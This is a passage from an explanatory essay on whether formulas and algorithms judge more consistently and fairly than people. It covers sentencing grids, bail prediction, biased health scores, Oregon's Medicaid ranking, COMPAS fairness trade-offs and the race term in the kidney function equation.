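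Differences in judges' general severity explained little of the disparity in their sentences. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in each of thirteen cases from 1, the most severe, to 50. One judge was always among the eleven or so most severe, but most judges' ranks varied from case to case. A judge whose average rank was 27 gave the second most severe sentence in one case and the least severe in another.

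This is noise between judges. The experiment did not measure noise within one judge, because no judge sentenced the same file twice. Partridge and Eldridge noted that each judge might have had a rational and consistent explanation for all his sentences, but that the explanations would have differed between judges. If so, formulas matching each judge's own views would have changed very little, and only a single formula that they all had to use would have brought their sentences closer together.

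### Philosophers and the order of questions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as the comparison groups', even though moral philosophers study difficult cases for a living.

Three years later, the same two researchers looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports the answers of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley case. In one, someone diverts a runaway boxcar with a switch. In the other, someone stops it by pushing a hiker in front of it or dropping him through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from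 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

Participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side, when it came first, and 4.2, slightly on the bad side, when it came second. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both acts the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Half the participants were told to reflect, made to wait fifteen seconds and reminded to think about other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. Having a stable opinion beforehand or claiming expertise on these very problems did not reduce the effect either.

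Ratings of the push changed by only 0.3. This fits the pattern in *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), where order changes ratings only of normally acceptable acts, and only when they come right after an act that people find unacceptable. Perhaps people who have just condemned the push feel that they should be harder on the switch as well. If so, their wish to be coherent made their judgements noisier.

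The wording of a case also affected philosophers. In a version of the epidemic problem, 32% of them chose the risky programme under the "saved" wording and 79% under the "die" wording. One defence, similar to Gigerenzer's, is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". But the same words had a weaker effect when participants had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording, which this defence does not predict.

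The evidence that the order of cases affects philosophers' principles is less clear. In the first study, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, after one order of cases and 46% after the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find this difference in the second study, where the figures were 59% and 62%. So it would be premature to conclude that philosophers' principles depend on the order of cases, even if many of their verdicts do.

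### The same patients on different days

Each participant in these experiments saw only one order, so the results show that order changed the groups' answers but don't show that any particular person contradicted themselves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested the same people repeatedly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Participants judged sixty pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the pairs in every session, swapping the patients' positions and reordering their details to make the repetition hard to notice.

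In one difficult pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative. The second would gain twenty years, had waited three and supported nobody. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. On average, they made their own usual choice about 86% of the time, compared with 99% for the easy pairs. In the larger experiment, 47 of the 52 people whose answers the researchers analysed changed at least one answer.

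People do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste. In this pair, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on the answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, in effect inferring a personal points system from that person's choices. People changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar totals under their own weights.

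The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' choices over all possible pairs. Two models of the same person made the same choice about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of different people. Sixty answers are too few to recover a rule exactly, so even models of an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule made the same choice only 89% of the time. Perhaps half of the apparent disagreement within one person therefore comes from the method.

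A much larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. The researchers concluded that choices alone can't show which changes a computer model should copy, because they don't reveal why someone changed.

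People sometimes have good reasons to change their moral judgments. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) examines how people explained their choices about who should receive a kidney. When asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether dependents matter. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A formula based on their first answers would have preserved their least considered opinions.

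All the participants in these studies were making imaginary decisions, and few if any were transplant doctors, who might be steadier.

### Parole before and after lunch

The most famous evidence of inconsistency is among the weakest. In 2011, Shai Danziger and two colleagues reported on 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day. The rate fell to almost zero before a meal break, returned to about 65% afterwards, and fell the same way before the next break. Many readers concluded that prisoners stayed in jail because judges were hungry or tired.

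Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and unrepresented prisoners usually came last. Prisoners without a lawyer won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

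In 2016, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner also pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, about seven minutes compared with five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore hear mostly short ones at the end of a session, and these usually end in refusal. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce a large part of the drop in favourable rulings even if hunger had no effect.

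Fatigue may still make some difference. But if the weakest cases came just before lunch, a points system would also refuse more requests then, so the falling approval rate alone does not show that the judges were inconsistent.

### A model of the judge against the judge

Better evidence for formulas comes from a surprising discovery, which is that a formula copied from a person's judgements can be more accurate than that person. Suppose a judge's sentences, in months, follow this rule:

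sentence = 2 × severity + 1 × record + random error

Severity runs from 1 to 10, and record is the number of earlier convictions. The error is either +3 or −3, with equal probability, and is unrelated to the case. A defendant with a severity of 6 and three earlier convictions should get 15 months by the judge's own standards, but gets 12 or 18.

A statistician collects several hundred of the judge's sentences and finds the weights that fit them best. Because her errors are unrelated to severity or record, they nearly cancel out, and the weights come out close to 2 and 1. The fitted model gives this defendant 15 months every time. If the judge's weights are correct, the model makes almost none of her errors, even though it was fitted to sentences that contain them.

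Now suppose she gives too little weight to past convictions, each of which should add three months. The right sentence is then 2 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 21 months.

| | Judge, lenient day | Judge, harsh day | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 12 | 18 | 15 |
| Months too short | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Error squared | 81 | 9 | 36 |

Statisticians often square errors so that large ones count for more. The judge's average squared error is 45, which is the model's 36 plus 9 for her random variation. The model still does better on average, but it reproduces her wrong weight as well as her right one. Every defendant with this record now gets a sentence six months too short, whereas the judge sometimes came within three months by luck.

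The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested the idea in 1970 on 29 clinical psychologists, who had used a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to imitate each psychologist's judgements, then compared the psychologists' and the formulas' answers with the patients' actual diagnoses. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, the psychologists averaged 0.28 and the formulas 0.31, so the formulas were slightly better but still not accurate.

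In 1979, Robyn Dawes showed that the psychologists' weights had contributed little to this success. Formulas with random weights did almost as well, at 0.30, as long as each feature counted in the right direction. Equal weights did better, at 0.34. The psychologists had helped mainly by choosing the features and knowing whether more of each was a good or bad sign, and after that it was enough to add the features up the same way each time.

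Random weights would be a poor way to allocate a kidney, though. Arthur and the committee agree that waiting should count in a patient's favour and disagree only about how much, but that is enough to change who comes first.

### When there is no diagnosis to check

Goldberg could tell that the formulas were better because he had the diagnoses to check them against. Similar studies have compared predictions with students' later grades. The hospital can likewise check a formula's predictions of how long patients survive, but no record will show who ought to have received the kidney.

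The example of the judge may seem to avoid this problem. Her random variation would have added 9 to the average squared error whatever the right sentence was. So removing it should help even if nobody knows the right sentence, as long as there is one and small errors are less serious than large ones.

This reasoning works for the length of prison sentences, but not for a choice between two people. Suppose the committee would pick Arthur over Carla at 60% of its meetings. A model fitted to its choices would pick Arthur every time. That raises the success rate from 60% to 100% if Arthur is the right choice, but lowers it from 40% to zero if Carla is. Removing the noise therefore helps only if the committee is right more often than wrong, and nobody can know that without already knowing who should get the kidney.

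### Sentencing by grid

The United States has tried using a formula to set real criminal sentences. Marvin Frankel, who chaired the subcommittee behind the 1974 experiment, had proposed that a national commission write rules for judges. Congress created the commission in 1984, and its guidelines took effect in November 1987.

The guidelines use a grid with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record. Each of the 258 cells contains a range of months. For example, robbery starts at level 20. Robbing a bank adds 2 levels, and showing a gun adds 5. A defendant who accepts responsibility usually gets 3 levels off:

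20 + 2 + 5 − 3 = 24

For someone with little or no criminal record, level 24 means 51 to 63 months in prison. Someone with two earlier prison terms of more than thirteen months each would normally fall in the third column, where the range is 63 to 78 months. At first the ranges were binding, so a judge could choose freely within the range but needed an unusual circumstance to go outside it.

Anderson, Kling and Stith, in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), compared judges who received similar mixes of cases. In the two years before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. From 1988 to 1993 the gap was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The guidelines seem to have reduced the differences, though perhaps by less than their supporters hoped.

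These figures are hard to interpret because they describe the sentences judges announced rather than the time prisoners served. Before the guidelines, the parole board could reduce differences in time served, but the 1984 law abolished parole for new federal offenders. Those differences may therefore have fallen by less than the figures suggest.

Comparing judges' average sentences also misses much of their disagreement. Suppose one judge gives four years for drug offences and two for fraud, and another does the opposite. If they hear equal numbers of each, both average three years, though every defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case. Partridge and Eldridge found that most disagreement was of this kind, so the grid could have removed a lot of it without changing the averages much.

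### After the grid became advisory

In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges could raise a sentence based on facts that no jury had found. The Court kept the grid but made it advisory. Judges must still calculate the range, but they can depart from it if they give reasons.

Crystal Yang, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, studied nearly 400,000 defendants and reported in 2014 that differences between judges had roughly doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Judges appointed after the ruling followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under them when they were binding. Together with the earlier fall in differences between judges, this is good evidence that a shared formula makes judges sentence more alike when they have to follow it.

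Advice has not had the same effect everywhere. TRAC's *The Impact of the Identity of the Judge on Sentencing* (2021), from a research centre at Syracuse University, used data up to the end of 2020 and found that judges differed widely at some federal courthouses and largely agreed at others. TRAC has also warned that estimates of disparity depend heavily on the method and its assumptions, so Yang's finding that disparity doubled is more reliable evidence that it rose than of how much it rose.

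Critics have also complained that the grid treated unlike cases alike. The commission told judges that a defendant's education, work record and family ties were not ordinarily relevant. A woman who carried one package of heroin for her boyfriend started from the same level as the dealer who owned it, because the level depended on the weight of the drug. She could get a few levels off for playing a minor part, but her reasons hardly counted. Kate Stith, one of the three researchers who found that the grid had narrowed the gap between judges, attacked it on similar grounds in a 1998 book with the federal judge José Cabranes.

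A shared formula can also lead every court to apply the same wrong weight. The guidelines originally counted one gram of crack cocaine as heavily as a hundred grams of powder, a ratio that came from a 1986 law. Judges who followed the guidelines closely applied that ratio consistently until it began to change. Congress reduced it to 18 to 1 in 2010.

Critics also complain that discretion moved from judges to prosecutors. Under present law, the prosecutor in the bank robbery can charge the use of the gun as a separate crime, which adds at least seven years. The five levels for the gun then no longer apply, so the robbery falls to level 19, or 30 to 37 months. With the minimum 84 months added, the total is 114 to 121 months, about twice the original range.

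The robber did the same thing either way, and the grid gives consistent results for each set of charges. But two prosecutors may charge him differently, usually without explaining why in open court. Yang found that charging decisions were an important source of the differences in sentences, and that prosecutors seemed to take the judge's identity into account. Hartley and Tillyer, in *Inter-district variation and disparities in federal sentencing outcomes*, also report that sentencing varies between districts, and that critics think the guidelines have failed to make punishment uniform.

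### Good reasons for different answers

Defenders of human judgement can say that some of this inconsistency is not an error. When the judge in the example gives 18 months instead of 15, she may have noticed that the defendant threatened a witness. The statistician's formula doesn't include threats, so the extra three months look random. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example in 1954. A formula may predict correctly that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

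An irritable judge can find an exceptional fact in every file that seems to justify overruling the formula. One remedy is to let her overrule it only if she writes down why. If threatening a witness is a good reason to add three months to one defendant's sentence, it is also a good reason in the next case where a defendant does the same, and someone can add it to the formula. McDowell would expect the list of additions never to end. Even so, a colleague can check a written reason and ask why it did not apply to last week's defendant.

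Hidden differences between cases cannot explain the inconsistent choices in the kidney experiments, because the repeated patients were identical. The participants might still say they were in reasonable doubt about whom to choose. Boerstler and colleagues consider the possibility that some were indifferent between patients with similar claims, in which case choosing one on Monday and the other on Thursday would not contradict anything they believed. But they point out that the patients are not indifferent to who is chosen.

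The fifty judges have a better defence, because they may have held different but sensible views about what punishment is for. A common formula would impose one of those views on everybody, and it might be the wrong one. Supporters of a formula can reply that a defendant should not get three years or twenty depending on which judge is free that morning. A published rule is also easier to challenge, because critics can object to a specific number, as they did with the ratio for crack.

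If two patients' claims really are equal, a lottery is fairer than letting the committee's mood decide, because it gives each patient a known chance. The hospital could decide that patients whose totals are within one point of each other have equal claims. Carla has 10 points and Beth has 9, so they would draw lots. Arthur, whose 8 points put him two behind Carla, would probably ask why the limit was one point and not two.

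## Whether formulas remove bias

Although the hospital's points system is consistent, it disadvantages everyone in Arthur's district, where patients see a specialist three years late. But the committee might not know about the delay either, and its members may have prejudices of their own. Anyone considering a formula needs to know whether it is less biased than whoever would otherwise decide. The best evidence that formulas can be less biased comes from bail decisions.

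### Bail in New York

After an arrest in New York City, a judge has a few minutes to decide whether to release the defendant until the case ends. When researchers studied these hearings, state law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court, which is a prediction a computer can also make.

For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on the city's cases from 2008 to 2013. It combined many small decision trees, each of which sorts cases using a few yes-or-no questions. The program used only information that the judges also had at the hearing, such as the charge and the criminal record, and it was not given the defendant's race. It only estimated risk. It becomes a moral formula when someone adds a rule about whom to jail, such as jailing the riskiest defendants first.

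The judges often released people the program rated very risky, including about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. More than half of those released from that group then failed to appear. The researchers estimated that if the city chose whom to jail by risk, it could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, but the researchers also estimated reductions in every other category they examined, including violent crime.

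The obvious weakness of these estimates is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Suppose two young men have identical records, but only one has a mother who comes to the hearing. The judge releases that man and jails the other. The released man returns to court, so the program treats men with this record as safe, although its data include outcomes only for those whose mothers came. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem. The data come from the same human decisions that the program is supposed to improve.

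Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge jails 10 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge jails 20. The researchers can let the program choose 10 more to jail from the 90 the lenient judge released, whose behaviour they know. Both methods then jail 20, and nobody has to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. The program's choices prevented more crime than the strict judges' choices did.

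The two headline estimates go further than this because the program would also release people whom even lenient judges jailed. The estimates depend on those people behaving much like released defendants with similar files. The researchers still found gains when they allowed for errors in this assumption, so the exact percentages are less certain than the conclusion that the judges made harmful mistakes. Courthouse News reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

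Black defendants made up about 57% of the people the judges jailed. If the program jailed only the riskiest people, that share would rise slightly, to about 60%. When the researchers required it to release the same proportion of every racial group, it still cut crime by about 23%. The program could therefore reduce both crime and racial disparities, but only if someone set it to reduce the disparities.

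A program using New York's bail data can treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants who would behave equally well, even if race is left out, because other details in the file vary with race.

### A score that measured the wrong thing

American health systems use commercial scores to find patients with complicated illnesses who need extra help, such as a nurse who calls between appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these scores at a large hospital, where patients in the top 3% automatically entered the programme that provided this help. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

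The score did not use race, and it accurately predicted how much a patient would cost. The designers used cost as a measure of need because sick people usually cost more and insurers already have the bills. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, by about $1,800 a year in this hospital. Black patients often have more trouble getting care, which lowers their costs, so their scores understated how sick they were.

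Obermeyer and colleagues calculated what would happen if the hospital kept replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold for extra help with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those who received extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That calculation uses illnesses the patients actually had, but a score has to predict them. The researchers also trained new scores, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when a score predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The company that made the original score confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost. With that version, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores was 84% smaller.

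Statistics could reveal this mistake in measurement only because nearly everyone agreed that the programme was for sick people, not for people whose care was expensive. Counting chronic conditions is also a choice. A nurse's calls might do more for someone with two conditions who keeps forgetting his insulin than for someone with six who is already well cared for. If the programme should help whoever would benefit most, the corrected score also measures the wrong thing.

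### What Oregon's formula valued

Around 1990, Oregon tried to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, to everyone below the poverty line. To afford this, it would stop paying for the least valuable treatments. A commission of eleven people, five of them doctors, had to rank treatments for hundreds of conditions, and it began with a formula:

priority = cost / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

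A lower figure meant a higher place on the list. The state asked about a thousand residents by telephone to rate various disabilities and symptoms, to find out how much people valued different states of health. The method is close to Bentham's sum, with cost added.

The first list was so strange that the commission abandoned it. CancerNetwork quotes a description of it as "disastrous", because the computer had made nappy rash a top health concern. The physician David Hadorn published some of the figures in 1991. Two of the treatments, with the last column worked out from his rounded numbers, were:

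| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splint for a painful jaw joint | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | $123.1 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123.4 |

The splint ranked just above an operation that many patients would die without. The state could buy 58 splints for the price of one operation, and reducing 58 people's jaw pain for five years adds up to about as much benefit as extending one life by 48 years.

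Some of the odd rankings probably came from poor estimates of cost and duration. But this comparison would be disturbing even with perfect data, because it follows from adding up small benefits until they outweigh a life. A strict utilitarian could accept it and say that the public is biased, neglecting the 58 because an emergency is more vivid. The commissioners rejected it and saw the bias in the formula, though both sides could agree about every number in the table.

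The commission then sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as maternity care, and ranked the categories by their value to patients and to society. It ranked treatments within each category and moved some by hand where the result seemed unreasonable. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the revised list had 709 entries, and treatment for bacterial pneumonia ranked first.

The federal government rejected this list in August 1992. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the decision. Federal officials found considerable evidence that the ranking treated the life of a disabled person as less valuable than other lives, which was inconsistent with the new Americans with Disabilities Act. They thought the telephone survey had turned stereotypes into numbers, because people without a disability tend to underestimate the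 quality of life of people with one. Oregon's commission had noticed that people who had experienced a problem considered it less severe than others did.

Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the final ranking. The officials pointed to Oregon's own test, which replaced all the survey's values with 0.5. More than 120 treatments moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161, so the survey mattered a lot. The test can't show how much of the survey's influence was prejudice, because setting every value to 0.5 also removes any accurate information about how bad each condition is.

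The officials also objected that a liver transplant was 366th on the list for most patients with cirrhosis, but 690th, too low for coverage, if alcohol had caused the cirrhosis. They saw no medical reason for the difference and concluded that Oregon was excluding people because of alcoholism, which counts as a disability.

It may seem that Oregon should have asked disabled people for the numbers. That would help in one way and hurt in another. Suppose the public rates life with paralysed legs at 0.5, and people who live with the condition rate it at 0.8. Compare the value of two treatments, each of which has an effect that lasts ten years:

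| Treatment | Public's rating | Patients' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the life of someone whose legs stay paralysed | 5 | 8 |
| Curing the paralysis | 5 | 2 |

Using the patients' rating gives more weight to their lives but less to a cure. Nobody can choose the fairer number by arithmetic, and a single number may be the wrong way to value both lives and cures.

Oregon removed the survey's values from the ranking, and the federal government approved a revised plan in 1993. The argument continued into 2024, when Terdal thanked a state legislative committee for supporting a bill to ban such quality-of-life measures from the list.

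### COMPAS and the meaning of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, with whether those people reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

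Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a high score meant the same thing for everyone, since Black and white defendants who received one reoffended at about the same rate. Both sides' figures were correct. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) notes that even the overall error rate was similar for the two groups. The Center built its own risk tool, tested it on the records of 175,000 defendants in New York City, and found the same pattern that ProPublica had.

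The disagreement was about three quantities:

- *Precision* (PPV): the share of people with a high score who reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across groups.
- *False positive rate* (FPR): the share of people who do not reoffend but had a high score.
- *Miss rate* (FNR): the share of people who reoffend but had a low score. ProPublica's complaint was that this and the false positive rate were unequal.

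*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that an imperfect tool cannot make all three equal if the groups reoffend at different rates. To prove this, let *p* be the *base rate*, the share of a group that reoffends.

1. The people who reoffend and had a high score make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group.
2. For every one of them, (1 − PPV) / PPV people had a high score and did not reoffend. With a precision of 0.6, for example, there are 0.4 / 0.6, or two such people for every three who reoffend.
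3. Multiplying these gives the false positives as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, a higher *p* must produce a higher FPR. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both:

| | Group with p = 0.5 | Group with p = 0.3 |
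|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| High score, and reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| High score, but do not reoffend | 233 | 140 |
| All who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

A harmless person in the higher-risk group is more than twice as likely to get a high score, even though nobody has added a penalty for being in that group. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable once precision was equal for both groups.

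Suppose a court insists that the false positive rate must be 0.20 in both groups. If it kept the miss rate at 0.3 in the higher-risk group, the tool would have to predict better than it does now, because precision there would have to rise to 0.78. A high score would then mean a 78% risk in that group and a 60% risk in the other. If the court instead kept precision at 0.6, the tool would miss 350 of the 500 people in that group who reoffend, up from 150. Many of their victims would probably come from the same neighbourhoods as the harmless defendants the court wanted to protect.

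Each side's standard has some merit. Precision measures how likely a defendant with a high score is to reoffend, which is what a judge reading that score wants to know. The false positive rate matters to defendants who will not reoffend, because it measures how likely the tool is to mark them as dangerous.

Each standard can also be met in plainly unfair ways. If the police started arresting hundreds of harmless white people for jaywalking, the tool would give most of them low scores, and the false positive rate for white defendants would fall without anybody being treated better. Equal precision can hide discrimination too. If a lender ignored everything about applicants except their neighbourhood, its scores might still match the average risk in each place, but careful borrowers in poor areas would lose their chance of a loan.

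The formula for FPR therefore shows that people have to choose and what they would give up with each choice, but it gives no reason for choosing one option over another. Chouldechova makes the same point when she writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Her theorem does at least show that better statistics cannot give both sides everything they want.

The base rates are open to dispute too. COMPAS data record arrests, and if the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the 51% partly measures policing. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson considers three remedies that critics have proposed: leaving out information that varies with race, forcing the predictions to be equal, and rejecting algorithms. She finds them superficial at best and harmful at worst, because any prediction based on an unequal past will reproduce its inequality, including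 a judge's own estimate of risk.

Mayson suggests responding to high scores differently, for example by offering people support instead of jailing them. If a high score brings help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive is someone who gets help he didn't need, and the group with more false positives is no longer obviously the one with a complaint.

### Is a formula's bias easier to correct?

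Many defenders of formulas admit all this but reply that a formula's faults are at least easier to find and fix than a person's. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the bail study and the health score study, has compared the latter with an experiment on human bias that he and Marianne Bertrand published in 2004. They sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with names common among white people received 50% more calls than similar ones with names common among Black people. The experiment took months, and because each employer received only a few CVs, the researchers could not tell which employers had discriminated. To find the bias in the health score, researchers needed only the hospital's records, and the company could change the score for every patient at once.

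This argument is strong where people have access to the formula. They can run the same file through it twice, changing one detail, and compare the results, whereas a judge who sees the same file again may remember her last answer or make excuses for it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) also emphasise that the alternative in criminal justice is human decisions that are themselves inconsistent, mistaken and unequal between groups.

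But companies often keep their formulas secret. *Psychological AI* states that COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables and predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. COMPAS's maker has said that the risk score itself uses only six inputs. Outsiders can inspect so little that they have to argue about whether the number is six or 130. The reply also applies less well to language models, whose biases nobody can trace to a particular weight.

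Someone with access also has to check for bias. The hospital in the health score study had the cost figures for years before anyone compared them with the patients' illnesses by race. Where people disagree about what should count, as they did in Oregon, examining the formula more closely only makes the disagreement clearer. The history of the kidney function equation shows how much a correction can achieve and how long it can take.

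### The race term in the kidney equation

Doctors use the level of *creatinine* in the blood, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. The result, called eGFR, is roughly the amount of blood the kidneys can clean in a minute. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a transplant when this figure falls to 20.

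In 1999, researchers added a term for race to the equation. AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the term to studies with few Black patients and a false theory about differences in their creatinine. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, explain that the term made a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than those of a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex.

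In a 2009 version, the term multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. Suppose two women of the same age have the same creatinine, and the rest of the equation gives 18 for both. The white woman starts to collect waiting time, but the Black woman doesn't, because her result is 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. Her result will reach 20 only when the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.3. If that figure falls by two points a year, this will take more than four months. She would already have been about a year behind, because a white patient with the same decline would have qualified when the figure reached 20. The delay is like the one in Arthur's district, except that the formula itself caused it.

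The bias was in one visible number, which made it unusually easy to remove. A new equation that left out race appeared in 2021. OPTN, the network that runs the American transplant system, banned race-based equations in July 2022. In January 2023, it gave transplant programmes a year to search their lists for Black patients who would have qualified earlier and to restore the waiting time they had lost.

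In a study published in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and his colleagues measured the effects by following 181,314 candidates of all races. By June 2025, 21,119 Black candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and, according to ConsultantLive, a total of 51,061 years. AP reports that the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change and then levelled off. Of the candidates who received extra time, 7,484 had a transplant during the study, though some would have had one anyway.

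The rate for other patients did not change significantly, and it remained highest for white patients. A doctor not involved in the research took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed anyone else. That is plausible on average, but the total number of transplants was also growing at the time. When the number of kidneys is fixed, moving one patient up the list makes someone else wait longer.

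AP reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time, perhaps because some had learned of their illness only when their kidneys failed, or because some hospitals had fewer staff to search old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* looked at 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 received time, and 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed to prove their case.

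The new equation also has errors. Its developers, Lesley Inker and her colleagues, compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated kidney function by 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. It treats equal blood tests equally, unlike the old one, but its errors still differ between the groups. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the difference. The people who chose the new equation had to decide which errors were more acceptable, much as a court does with COMPAS.

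A correction also doesn't reach every place where people use the formula. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that American health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) was still urging pharmacists to stop setting drug doses with a 1970s equation derived from a sample of 249 white men. Other specialties are reviewing their formulas too, and KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number that have moved away from using race.

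However, removing race from a formula does not always remove bias. The health score put Black patients at a disadvantage without using race, just as the kidney equation did while using it. In both cases, people found the fault by comparing the formula's results with something they trusted more, such as a direct measurement or a count of illnesses.

The hospital could compare districts in the same way and credit Arthur with the three years he lost, which would put him ahead of Carla. She did nothing to cause the delay and could reasonably ask for proof of it. Arthur's proof may depend on whether his old doctor kept the blood tests.

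## Whether moral judgement is better without emotion

Nobody had to dislike Black patients for the health score to put them at a disadvantage. A decision can be biased without any feeling behind it, so removing emotion is a separate promise from removing bias. It is an improvement only if moral judgement is better without emotion, and people who argue about this often run three claims together:

- *Emotion distorts judgement*: it makes people misread the facts or give some things too much weight.
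- *Emotion reveals what matters*: it makes people notice things they would otherwise miss.
- *Emotion moves people to act*: without it, they would not do what they judge to be right.

All three can be true of one feeling. The committee member's pity for Carla's children made her ask about their care. It may also make her overrate Carla's chance of surviving the operation, and lead her to spend the evening ringing other hospitals in search of a second kidney. A program without pity would avoid her mistake, but the hospital would need something else to prompt the question and the phone calls.

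### The case for detachment

The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, thought that virtue is the only real good. In their view, anyone who feels fear, grief or anger has falsely judged that something else, such as money or reputation, is truly good or bad. A wise person would therefore not have these passions, but would keep some milder feelings, such as joy in acting well and caution about acting badly.

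In *On Anger*, the Roman Stoic Seneca describes how the commander Gnaeus Piso condemned a soldier who had returned from leave without his companion, assuming that the soldier had killed him. The companion turned up just before the execution, so the centurion stopped it and took both men back to Piso. Piso had all three put to death: the soldier because he had already been sentenced, the companion because he had caused the sentence, and the centurion because he had disobeyed an order. Seneca thought that a reasonable judge tries to give a just verdict, while an angry one tries to make his verdict look just. Piso had a rule for each death, so making him state his reasons would not have saved anybody.

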